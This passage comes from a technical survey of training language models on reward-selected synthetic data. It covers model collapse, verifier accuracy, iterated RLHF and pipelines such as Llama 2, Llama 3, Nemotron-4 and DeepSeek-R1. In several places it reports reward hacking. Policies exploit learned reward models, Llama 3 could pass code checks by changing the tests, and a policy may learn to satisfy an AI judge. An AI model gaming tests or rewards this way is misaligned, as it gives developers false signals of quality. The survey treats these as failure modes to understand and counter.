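| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 32% | 44% | 24% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 12% | 46% | 42% | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 4% | 39% | 58% | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 20% | 80% | 1.40 | 0.36 |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 2% | 98% | 1.49 | 0.22 |

The reward rises in every round, but quality peaks after two rounds and ends below where it started. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, grows each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that this variance eventually vanishes. Each round raises the reward by reducing the differences between responses, so later rounds have less variation to select from.

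They also prove that the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to the responses with the highest reward. With a verifier that gives only 0 or 1, every correct answer has the highest reward, so only the wrong answers disappear and the correct ones keep their original proportions relative to each other. A reward model with finer scores removes variety even among good answers, because only the highest-scoring ones remain.

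Mixing in data from the original distribution limits the drift. In the example, if half of each round's training data comes from the original model, the shares settle at 37% brief, 31% detailed and 32% padded. Quality is 0.37, below the peak but above the starting value, and the policy stays 0.21 nats from the original. Without mixing, that distance would approach 2.30 nats.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on this distance that holds only when selected responses make up less than $1/K$ of the data. With four candidates and 10% selected responses, the limit is 0.41 nats. Many pipelines use a much larger share, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, although the example shows that the loop can still settle.

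They tested the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the generator produced 50,000 images, and the selection step kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. A second reward was the highest probability the classifier gave to any class. Although this reward did not target a particular class, the classes' shares of the images became steadily more unequal, because the classifier gave higher probabilities for some classes than for others. When real images carried two-thirds of the weight in training, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

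Using more than one reward function can also preserve variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) analyses a loop that selects responses with one reward function a fraction $q$ of the time and with a second function otherwise. If the highest-scoring responses under each function score poorly under the other, the policy keeps producing both groups, and the share of responses favoured by the first function stays near $q$. As with ensembles, this does not help if the reward models share a bias, because their highest-scoring responses then overlap.

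### How good a verifier has to be

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) asked how accurate selection must be to prevent collapse, which they define as a new model doing worse than the model that generated its data. Their theory covers a simple classifier with two possible labels and unlimited data. Let $p$ be the share of generated labels that are wrong, $\phi$ the probability that the verifier keeps a correct label and $\psi$ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. The new classifier learns perfectly if $p$ is below

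$$p_* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if $p$ is above it. The condition is equivalent to correct labels outnumbering wrong ones after filtering. If 80% of labels are wrong and the verifier keeps every correct label but only a fifth of the wrong ones, 20 correct and 16 wrong labels remain out of 100, which is enough.

The first experiment trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Its predictions were right to within 1% for 20.2% of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was right for only 19.2%.

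Feng and colleagues then trained new transformers on up to 10 million of the first model's answers. Without verification, the new model did worse than the first one despite having 50 times as much data. A perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. Verifiers that let through some wrong answers at random also helped, and the new model matched the first at a $p_*$ of about 0.65. At that point the verifier accepts about 54% of wrong answers, so only around a third of the accepted answers are right. The new model could apparently learn from mostly wrong answers, perhaps because many were close to the truth or wrong in different directions.

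The second experiment used news summaries. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. Selecting the model's summaries by their word overlap with the human ones worked best, and training on the top eighth beat training on the full set of human summaries. But this selection method needs a human summary of every article, so the result does not show that human summaries are unnecessary.

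Llama 2 also improved when it trained on the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. Using Llama 3 to select from Llama 2's output worked little better than choosing at random, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries. A model that writes better is therefore not always good at selecting another model's responses. Feng and colleagues attribute Llama 2's success partly to the extra articles, which contained information it had not trained on. In the eigenvalue task, letting the model itself choose among several answers to the same question did not help.

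These experiments covered one round of selection. A verifier that is good enough for one round may not be good enough for many.

### Convergence to a biased verifier

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied many rounds of retraining in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their theory, a model estimates the coefficients of a linear regression from a small set of real data and then generates new data. A verifier rejects points too far from what its own assumed coefficients predict, and the model re-estimates the coefficients from the remaining points.

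The error after one round has three parts. Synthetic variance comes from randomness in the generated data and shrinks as the model generates more of it. Verification variance is the random error from the original estimate that remains after filtering. Verification bias is the systematic shift towards the verifier's errors. Filtering helps when it removes more random error than it adds bias.

A simplified version with one coefficient shows what happens over time. Suppose the first estimate has a mean squared error of 4, all of it from random error, and each round moves the estimate halfway to the verifier's value. Suppose also that the model generates enough data to make synthetic variance negligible.

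| Error in the verifier's value | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1.56 | 1.52 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.25 | 5.31 | 6.95 | 9 |

An unbiased verifier keeps improving the estimate. With a mildly biased verifier, the error falls quickly and then rises part of the way back. A strongly biased one can improve the estimate in the first round before making it much worse. Yi and colleagues prove that, as the amount of verified data grows, the estimate converges to the verifier's value, which they call its "knowledge center". A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the value the estimate converges to.

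In their regression experiment, the estimate did end up at the verifier's value instead of the true one after 60 rounds with a biased verifier. They also trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and used a verifier to keep the top 10% of its output for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator had a Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, of 21.17. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without filtering, the images degraded severely. However, the verifier had been trained on the 60,000 real images, so most of the improvement came indirectly from real data. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator plateaued early or got worse.

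The language experiment ran for 15 rounds with SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, on news summaries. The summaries improved at first and then levelled off, while those from an unfiltered version hardly changed. The verifier again measured word overlap with human summaries, so the experiment tests repeated filtering but provides little evidence about a judge with systematic biases.

### When selection works against quality

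Sometimes the people who select the data want the model to get worse. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) extend Ferbach and colleagues' model to a case in which some selectors follow a different reward, for example because a competitor pays them. The true reward still rises if the two rewards are positively correlated across the current model's outputs, but it may fall or fluctuate if the correlation is negative.

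One experiment used CIFAR-10 with an invented order of preference among the ten classes. When an attacker chose which 20% of preference labels to reverse, the generator produced more images from the least preferred classes and the average reward kept falling. Reversing 20% at random did less damage, although results varied between runs. Adding real images pulled the classes back towards their original proportions but did not restore the preferred ones. Real data can therefore limit the damage from bad selection, but it does not replace missing information about what people want.

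The same condition applies to a flawed reward model that nobody has attacked. If $q$ is true quality, the reweighting formula implies that average quality changes in each round by

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[q] - \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[q] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}(q,\,e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

The covariance depends on the responses the policy currently writes. In the example with three kinds of answer, the reward model correctly ranks 89% of random pairs of different kinds at the start but only 14% after three rounds, although its scores have not changed. Its accuracy falls because the brief answers, which it rightly scored low, have nearly disappeared, and most of the remaining pairs compare a detailed answer with a padded one, which it ranks wrongly. A reward model can therefore pass a test on the original policy's responses and still move the policy in the wrong direction a few rounds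 later.

### Retraining the reward model

One solution is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) four times. In each round, they collected new comparisons, retrained the reward model and ran PPO. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, labelled the comparisons in place of humans. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models they trained had 70 or 160 million.

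Overoptimisation decreased from round to round. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, true quality stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and nothing the team tried eliminated overoptimisation completely.

Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked best, but this also gave it more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the last round instead of 1,000. Using only the latest 1,000 still worked much better than stopping after the first round, so the benefit came partly from which responses were labelled, not just how many.

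The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting from the supervised model in every round was the most reliable, because damage from earlier rounds did not carry over. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover after overoptimising, since their responses had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting from a blend of the old and new parameters gave steady improvement, but did not catch up within four rounds. However, restarting discards whatever the last policy learned that cannot be relearned from the new reward model.

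Retraining can also make a reward model worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that when a policy exploits a reward model's blind spot, it also fills the next reward model's training data with responses from that blind spot, which can reinforce the error. In their simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. Wolf and colleagues guard against part of this problem by keeping the old comparisons and restarting the policy.

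Gauthier and colleagues' remedy is to penalize responses whose scores are likely to fall when the reward model is retrained. They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B with best-of-8 selection. When the correction used the true preferences, the resulting model won 63% of the comparisons with the standard method that were not ties. When it used only changes in the reward model's own scores, it won 55%, and nearly half of all comparisons were ties. Most of the benefit therefore depended on information a developer would not normally have.

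*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under some settings, repeated preference training on a model's own responses can oscillate indefinitely or lose nearly all variety, even with fresh comparisons.

### When another round helps

A frozen synthetic reward model gives a response the same score in round ten as in round one. In Ferbach and colleagues' idealised model, ten rounds of training with such a reward model lead to the same policy as one run of reinforcement learning with a tenth of the KL penalty. Extra rounds can help in practice, because an improved policy may produce good responses that were too rare to appear in the first set of samples. But more rounds cannot correct the reward model's errors, which may be why ReST's human raters preferred the output from a single round of sampling.

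*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses. A developer can get a little more out of the old comparisons this way, because the reward model's training focuses on the relevant kind of response, but the method adds no new judgements. An AI judge could label new responses, though Yi and colleagues' results suggest that the policy would then converge towards the judge's biases.

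Many rounds make the most sense when a program can check the answers and each round brings new prompts. With a learned reward model, a few rounds are safer, and each should include some of the original demonstrations or samples from earlier models. Meta found that a version of Llama 2 became worse at rhyming after training only on the latest model's samples. Before starting another round, a developer can ask people to compare a few hundred pairs of the current policy's responses. If the reward model's scores no longer match people's choices clearly more often than chance, it needs training on new labels before it selects more demonstrations.

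## Reward-selected data in large training pipelines

Large AI developers have trained assistants on reward-selected responses since at least 2023, usually with far more human data than ALMoST used. The table covers five systems whose developers described their training in detail. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 340B are general assistants. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 interprets images and plans actions for robots.

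| System | Source of the prompts | Writer of the selected responses | What selected them | Training after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Paid annotators | Earlier versions of the 70B model | Reward models trained on human comparisons | PPO, after the fourth version |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Annotators, and models for much of the coding data | Earlier versions of Llama 3 | A reward model trained on human comparisons, Llama 3 as a judge, and tests for code | DPO |
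| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia, 2024) | Models and real users | Mixtral, then early Nemotron models | A reward model trained on 10,000 human annotations | DPO, then a variant of it |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | Mostly exams, contests and coding sites | A version already trained by reinforcement learning | Answer checks, some of them by another model | GRPO |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 (Tencent, 2026) | Existing training questions with known answers | A version already trained by reinforcement learning | Answer checks, a model that assessed the reasoning, and agreement between samples | GRPO |

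### Llama 2

Meta's annotators wrote 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2 before the company stopped collecting them. Touvron, Martin and colleagues explain in *LLAMA 2* (2023) that they set aside millions of examples from outside datasets because a smaller number of carefully written new ones gave better results. The resulting models also differed markedly depending on which annotation vendor supplied the demonstrations.

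The team then compared 180 human-written responses with responses from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's were "often competitive" with the annotators'. They took this as a reason to spend more of the annotation budget on preference comparisons.

Annotators went on to provide more than 1.4 million comparisons. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model, chose the better one and rated how much better it was. Meta used these ratings to add a margin $m$ to the reward model's loss:

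$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin is larger when the preference is clearer. If the preferred response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the two scores further apart when the preference is clear.

Even with so many labels, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on only 63.2% of new helpfulness comparisons. Agreement was 80.7% when annotators called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw almost no difference. Selecting a demonstration often means choosing between similar candidates, where the model agrees with annotators less often.

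Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2 after SFT. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. After that, it ran PPO on the resulting model before sampling again. Each week, Meta collected new comparisons of the latest model's responses, which kept the reward models accurate as the policy changed. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated candidates. The smaller Llama 2 models were trained on its selected responses, a form of distillation.

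The third version, which Meta trained only on samples from the second, became worse at rhyming even though it improved overall. The team discovered this by examining its output. For later versions, Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues report that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

### Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 340B

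Meta ran six rounds of a similar process for Llama 3. In each round, one of the best recent models typically wrote 10 to 30 responses to each prompt from the annotators, and a reward model picked one as a demonstration. By the best-of-N formula, perfect imitation of this selection would move the model up to 1.4 nats per round with 10 samples and 2.4 with 30. Meta used DPO after SFT. It had also tried PPO, but DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially on instruction-following tests.

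Annotators still did some of the writing. After choosing the better of two responses, they could edit it or tell the model how to improve it, and the edited version ranked above both originals.

In the early rounds, the training data contained too many emoji, exclamation marks and apologies, which Meta reduced with hand-written rules. Meta also had Llama 3 rate each example as a second measure of quality. The reward model and Llama 3 often disagreed, so Meta kept an example if either one rated it highly. This method found the most good examples in an internal test, but it also lets through examples that only one model overrates.

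Training on its own code did not help the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, and sometimes made it worse, although the smaller models improved when they trained on a larger model's code. Meta therefore began running the code to check it. Llama 3 wrote a solution and tests for it, and if the solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The process produced about a million coding dialogues. The check was imperfect because the model could also pass by changing the tests.

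Models generated over 98% of the data Nvidia used to align Nemotron-4 340B. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, half as demonstrations and half to train the reward model.

The process resembles ALMoST on a larger scale. One model played both user and assistant in three-turn conversations, and the reward model filtered out conversations that scored below a threshold. The first generator was Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. An early Nemotron model trained on its output surpassed it and generated the next set of data. This does not show that selection alone can make a model better than the one that generated its training data, because the Nemotron model also started from a stronger pretrained model.

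Nvidia's reward model predicts separate human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then combines them into one score. Nvidia found that predicting separate ratings distinguished helpfulness from length better than training on comparisons did. On RewardBench's hard chat comparisons, the reward model was right 87% of the time, compared with 54% for a language model prompted to act as a judge. Nvidia had used such a judge to label its early preference data, then replaced it with the reward model. The ten thousand human annotations used to train the reward model were therefore very useful for telling apart responses of similar quality.

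The same reward model also ranked most of the response pairs for the training that followed SFT. Nvidia first used DPO, which increases the gap between the winning and losing responses however close they are in quality. Its own variant, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), aims for a gap that matches the reward model's scores:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\approx r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

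If two responses score 3.9 and 3.8, RPO trains the policy toward a gap of only 0.1, so the policy does not unlearn a good response that scored slightly lower. Three rounds of RPO raised the share of prompts on which the model followed every formatting instruction from 61.7% to 79.9%. RPO used 300,000 response pairs and DPO used 160,000, so the new objective may not explain the whole gain.

In a human evaluation on 136 prompts, the final model won 28% of its comparisons with a 2023 version of GPT-4, tied 47% and lost 25%. A mostly synthetic dataset could therefore produce a competitive assistant if a reward model trained on human judgements filtered it.

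### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to a pretrained model without using demonstrations, training it on problems whose answers a program could check (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). During training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

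To fix this, DeepSeek started again from the pretrained model and trained it in four stages:

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of a few thousand problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model rewrote more examples in the same way, people checked them, and the pretrained model learned from the result.
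2. This model went through reinforcement learning on checkable problems.
3. The model from stage 2 wrote several responses to each reasoning prompt, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions and other tasks. DeepSeek fine-tuned the original pretrained model on this combined set.
4. A second run of reinforcement learning used answer checks for reasoning and learned reward models for everything else.

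In stage 3, a program could not check every answer, so for some problems DeepSeek gave an earlier assistant, DeepSeek-V3, the reference answer and asked whether the response matched it. DeepSeek also used rules to remove reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

The table shows percentage scores after each stage. ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2.0 use an AI judge to compare a model's open-ended responses with another model's.

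| Training completed | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Stage 1, a few thousand demonstrations | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Stage 2, reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Stage 3, fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Stage 4, reinforcement learning on all tasks | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

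After stage 3, the fine-tuned model did at least as well on AIME as the model that generated its reasoning data. Imitation preserved the gains from reinforcement learning, much as in Hou and colleagues' experiments. Scores on open-ended questions rose most after stage 1, which used a few thousand demonstrations, and again after stage 4, which added learned reward models.

DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness reward model's training data using ArenaHard's judge prompt format. Part of the rise in the ArenaHard score in stage 4, from 75.6 to 92.3, may therefore reflect the policy learning to satisfy this kind of judge.

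DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps of reinforcement learning. The KL penalty then limits only how far the model has moved since the last replacement, so the model can keep changing over a long run.

Lambert notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the DeepSeek-R1 recipe.

### The same cycle for images and robots

In July 2026, Tencent applied this cycle to a model that locates objects, estimates distances and plans a robot's movements (*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, 2026). The model first learned a reasoning format from a few tens of thousands of demonstrations, which people and models produced together and Tencent verified individually. Reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

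Many of these tasks allow partial credit, which creates more of the score differences that reinforcement learning needs. The reward for a predicted box around an object increases with its overlap with the correct box. The reward for a predicted point falls in proportion to its distance from the target and is zero beyond 200 units. A language model judges a response only when no rule can be used to score it.

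The improved model then wrote four solutions to each question in a large set. Tencent applied three filters:

- The answer had to score above a threshold for its type of task.
- A language model assessed whether the reasoning was coherent and consistent with the image.
- Tencent favoured questions on which the four samples agreed, to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. This probably removed many hard questions, because often only one of the four samples would have been right.

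Tencent used the remaining examples, about a million, to fine-tune the pretrained model. The model that generated them had started from the same pretrained model and improved through reinforcement learning. Tencent didn't train that model on them because reinforcement learning had also narrowed the range of its output.

In the final stage, Tencent trained two copies of the model with reinforcement learning, one on tasks with partial credit and the other on right-or-wrong tasks, then merged their parameters. The partial-credit tasks favoured short, precise answers and the right-or-wrong tasks favoured longer reasoning, so training one model on both would have required a compromise. The merged model averaged 65.6 across 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for Qwen3.6-A3B, the best model of similar size in the comparison. This comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from the selected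 demonstrations.

### Why verifiers replaced reward models for checkable tasks

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because its researchers had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward models would have needed more compute and complicated the process. R1-Zero instead trained against verifiers for 10,400 steps. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1 did use learned reward models, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

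JetBrains, which makes programming tools, gives a similar reason for its coding model. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* that a program can check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data, so they did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

Their roughly 260,000 prompts include several kinds of task that a program can check. For JetBrains' own coding tasks, which cover twelve languages, the reward is the share of tests that the code passes. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the correct one. For tasks that use office tools such as a calendar or email, the verifier replays the model's actions and compares the result with the correct final state. Other verifiers check whether a response follows a required format.

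If Mellum 2's verifier could not score a response, the response received no reward, but if the verification service failed, the system tried again. Treating both cases as wrong answers would have added noise to an otherwise accurate reward. Kojic and colleagues also limited the number of multiple-choice questions, because too many could make the model worse at following instructions. Training with an accurate verifier can therefore still produce unwanted behavior if the prompts are too narrow.

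Verifiers and learned judges sometimes overlap. Mellum 2's verification system also includes a language model that grades free-form responses, and DeepSeek sometimes used DeepSeek-V3 to check answers. Comparing a response with a reference answer is still much easier than judging it without one.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LIBRA*, point out that rule-based rewards require carefully prepared reference answers and a fixed answer format, which limits the usable data. They therefore tested how well models could judge solutions to competition mathematics problems without seeing the correct answer. Half of the solutions were right, so guessing would score 50%. Judges that did not reason at length scored 55.1% to 69.1%, and existing reasoning models scored 73.7% to 78.7%.

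Zhou and colleagues used verifiers to train a better judge. They had DeepSeek-R1 assess solutions to problems with known answers and kept only the assessments that reached the correct verdict. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on these demonstrations, then improved it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The resulting judge can score solutions to problems without reference answers. It is a synthetic counterpart to a human-trained reward model, and its labels come from checked answers.

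### How developers choose open-ended responses

Most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer. For these, DeepSeek trained a synthetic reward model on comparisons labelled by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order, and only pairs with a clear average difference were kept. DeepSeek also chose pairs so that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, which addresses a bias that ALMoST's length filter may have strengthened. The final set contained 66,000 pairs.

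DeepSeek chose the demonstrations without this reward model. For most open-ended tasks, it reused examples from DeepSeek-V3's training and had a model write the reasoning for some of them. Human annotators then checked the results for accuracy. For tasks without a reliable reward, *DeepSeek-R1* describes the company's solution as human-annotated demonstrations followed by only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

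Other developers also use people where automatic checks are weakest. Upstage, a South Korean company, fine-tuned its Solar Open model on successful solutions, some from early reinforcement learning runs. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the team identified the hardest questions with a model trained to estimate difficulty, then manually inspected the reasoning and responses for those questions before using them. Tencent paid for annotators to label where people in videos were looking or pointing and what emotions they showed.

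Human work has therefore moved towards writing prompts, checking difficult examples, setting a style and supplying facts that models cannot reliably infer. The amount of human annotation ranges from more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 to about 20,000 annotated examples for Nemotron-4 340B. These counts exclude indirect human input, such as the exams and contests that supplied reference answers.

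### What the training reports cannot settle

Developers' reports on large training pipelines document a finished system and seldom include a run trained on human demonstrations alone. A fair test would need two models with the same starting point, prompts and later training, one fine-tuned on human responses and the other on selected model responses. The comparison of 180 examples in Llama 2 was between human and model responses, not between models trained on each kind.

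Comparing successive versions of one system doesn't solve this problem. Between versions of Llama 2, Meta updated the reward models and collected new prompts and demonstrations. DeepSeek's scores for each stage are more informative, but every stage changed both the data and the training method. Stage 3 of DeepSeek-R1, for example, introduced both 600,000 selected solutions and 200,000 other examples, so their separate effects can't be determined from its scores.

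The pretrained models may also have learned from text written by other assistants. DeepSeek pretrained on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic text, but found that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In early tests, Mellum 2 named Google as its developer, although JetBrains had not used Google's models to generate synthetic data. If the pretraining data already contains many examples of an assistant answering questions, a small or synthetic set of demonstrations may be enough to bring out that behaviour. The same set might have had much less effect on GPT-3 in 2020, before such text was common on the web.

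## Synthetic and human demonstrations compared

To find out whether model-written demonstrations can replace human ones, researchers would ideally train two copies of the same model, one on each kind, and keep everything else the same. A fair comparison has several requirements:

- Both copies start from the same pretrained model. ALMoST beat assistants trained on human demonstrations, but those assistants started from weaker models.
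- The prompts match, because people ask different questions from those that models invent.
- The number and length of the responses match. Models usually write more than people do, and judges tend to prefer longer answers.
- Both copies go through the same reinforcement learning afterwards, since it can make up for weak demonstrations.
- The evaluator does not favour either source. A language model acting as a judge may prefer text like its own.

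Most of the studies below use every response a model wrote, so they test distillation or plain self-training without ALMoST's selection by a reward model.

### Average quality

Human demonstrations vary greatly in quality, as the earlier results with Dolly's and OpenAssistant's data showed, and model-written ones vary too. For *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) had more than 50 open models respond to prompts from real users, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from one model at a time. The fine-tuned model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 41.0% with responses from Qwen2.5-72B, 17.3% with Qwen2-7B and 13.4% with Command R+. Command R+ is the largest of the three, with 104 billion parameters, yet training on its responses gave the lowest win rate, so ALMoST's rule that larger models give better responses might not hold across model families. A comparison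 between one human dataset and one model's output could therefore favor either.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compares using a strong model as a judge with using it to write demonstrations. In one pipeline, a model learned from GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's judgements for the other 90%. In the other, it learned from GPT-4's responses to all the prompts. Imitating GPT-4 worked as well or better with every base model, and replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave the same result. The evaluation should have favoured the pipeline with AI feedback, because the model that supplied the training judgements also judged the results.

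When GPT-4 wrote the initial demonstrations as well as judging responses, its judgements added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues illustrate a likely reason with a simulation of 100 possible responses, in which the teacher's responses centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave a better average result because the student responses being compared included almost no excellent ones to reinforce. This suggests that choosing among a weaker model's responses is a poor substitute for imitating a much stronger writer when one is available.

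Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback. People who write responses in bulk may lack the time or knowledge to make them detailed, yet still prefer detailed responses when they judge. In that case, a model can learn something from human comparisons that human demonstrations do not contain.

*Beyond Human Data*, the 2023 paper on a version of ReST, reports a clearer advantage for selected model output. Google's PaLM 2 models wrote solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and training on the solutions that passed a check worked better than training on human solutions. Part of the gain may have come from having more data, since the models could supply several correct solutions to a problem.

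*LIMA*, also from 2023, is the best-known case for a small human dataset. It fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about a thousand carefully chosen examples, most of them written by people. Human judges preferred this model's responses to those of an equally large model trained on Alpaca's much bigger synthetic dataset. However, the two datasets had different prompts, and Alpaca's responses came from an early model and were not selected by a reward model. The result is therefore better evidence for careful curation than for human authorship.

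### Factual accuracy and admitting ignorance

Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, report that synthetic data reduced hallucination more than crowdsourced data did. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to answer questions about a Samsung television, using passages from its manual. However, people wrote only the questions in the crowdsourced dataset, and Llama 3 wrote the answers. In the synthetic datasets, a model wrote both.

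FactScore in the table is the share of a response's claims that the manual supports, measured on 50 human-written questions. Three annotators also labelled responses to 100 questions. Half of these came from online forums, and many of the forum questions had no answer in the manual.

| Training data | FactScore | Hallucinated responses | Good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.8% | 13 | 75 |
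| Human questions, answers corrected by a person | 88.1% | 14 | 69 |
| Human questions, answers corrected by GPT-4o | 89.7% | 13 | 70 |
| GPT-4o's questions and answers | 91.2% | 9 | 78 |
| Llama 3's questions and answers | 92.1% | 7 | 82 |
| The same, with 100 examples of "I don't know" | 94.6% | 6 | 91 |

GPT-4o also corrected the answers in the last three datasets. The models trained on them did at least as well on human questions as the models trained on human questions, even though they had fewer examples (416 instead of 534, not counting the extra ones). But most of the differences are small for a test of this size. Only the last model gave significantly more good responses than Llama 3 did without further training.

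The second and third rows are closer to a comparison of people with models. A researcher and GPT-4o each corrected Llama 3's answers to the same questions. The models trained on these corrections were about equally accurate, though the one trained on GPT-4o's corrections gave slightly longer answers.

Lewis and colleagues made the examples of "I don't know" by replacing the right passage with a random one for 100 training questions and having Llama 3 respond. Its responses stated which information was missing. A model can therefore write useful demonstrations of admitting ignorance if someone designs a situation that calls for them. ALMoST's filter, by contrast, discarded responses that began with phrases such as "I don't know", so its reward model had few examples from which to learn when such a response is best.

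Human text can also supply the facts while a model supplies the wording. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model to filter and tidy web documents on subjects such as law, history and psychology, and to write an instruction that each document could answer. They then compared three possible responses on a quality rubric. The tidied document scored 50.8, an answer the model wrote without the document scored 54.3, and an answer it wrote with the document in view scored 54.9.

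The last two scores are close, but the difference was larger after training. Qwen3-8B averaged 55.2 across eight groups of abilities after training on answers written without the document, and 57.8 after training on answers written with it. Most of the gain came from instruction following and reading comprehension. The answers written with the document were also about a third shorter, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the result.

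### Familiar text is easier to imitate

One explanation for the success of model-written demonstrations is that a language model learns more easily from text it already finds probable. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the SFT loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

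*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) measured how predictable different responses to the prompts in the Dolly dataset were to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own responses, 2.60 on those of other models of similar size and 7.04 on human ones. For a response of 100 tokens, these are losses of about 28, 96 and 195 nats. A model therefore has to change far more to imitate human text, and much of that change is probably in wording.

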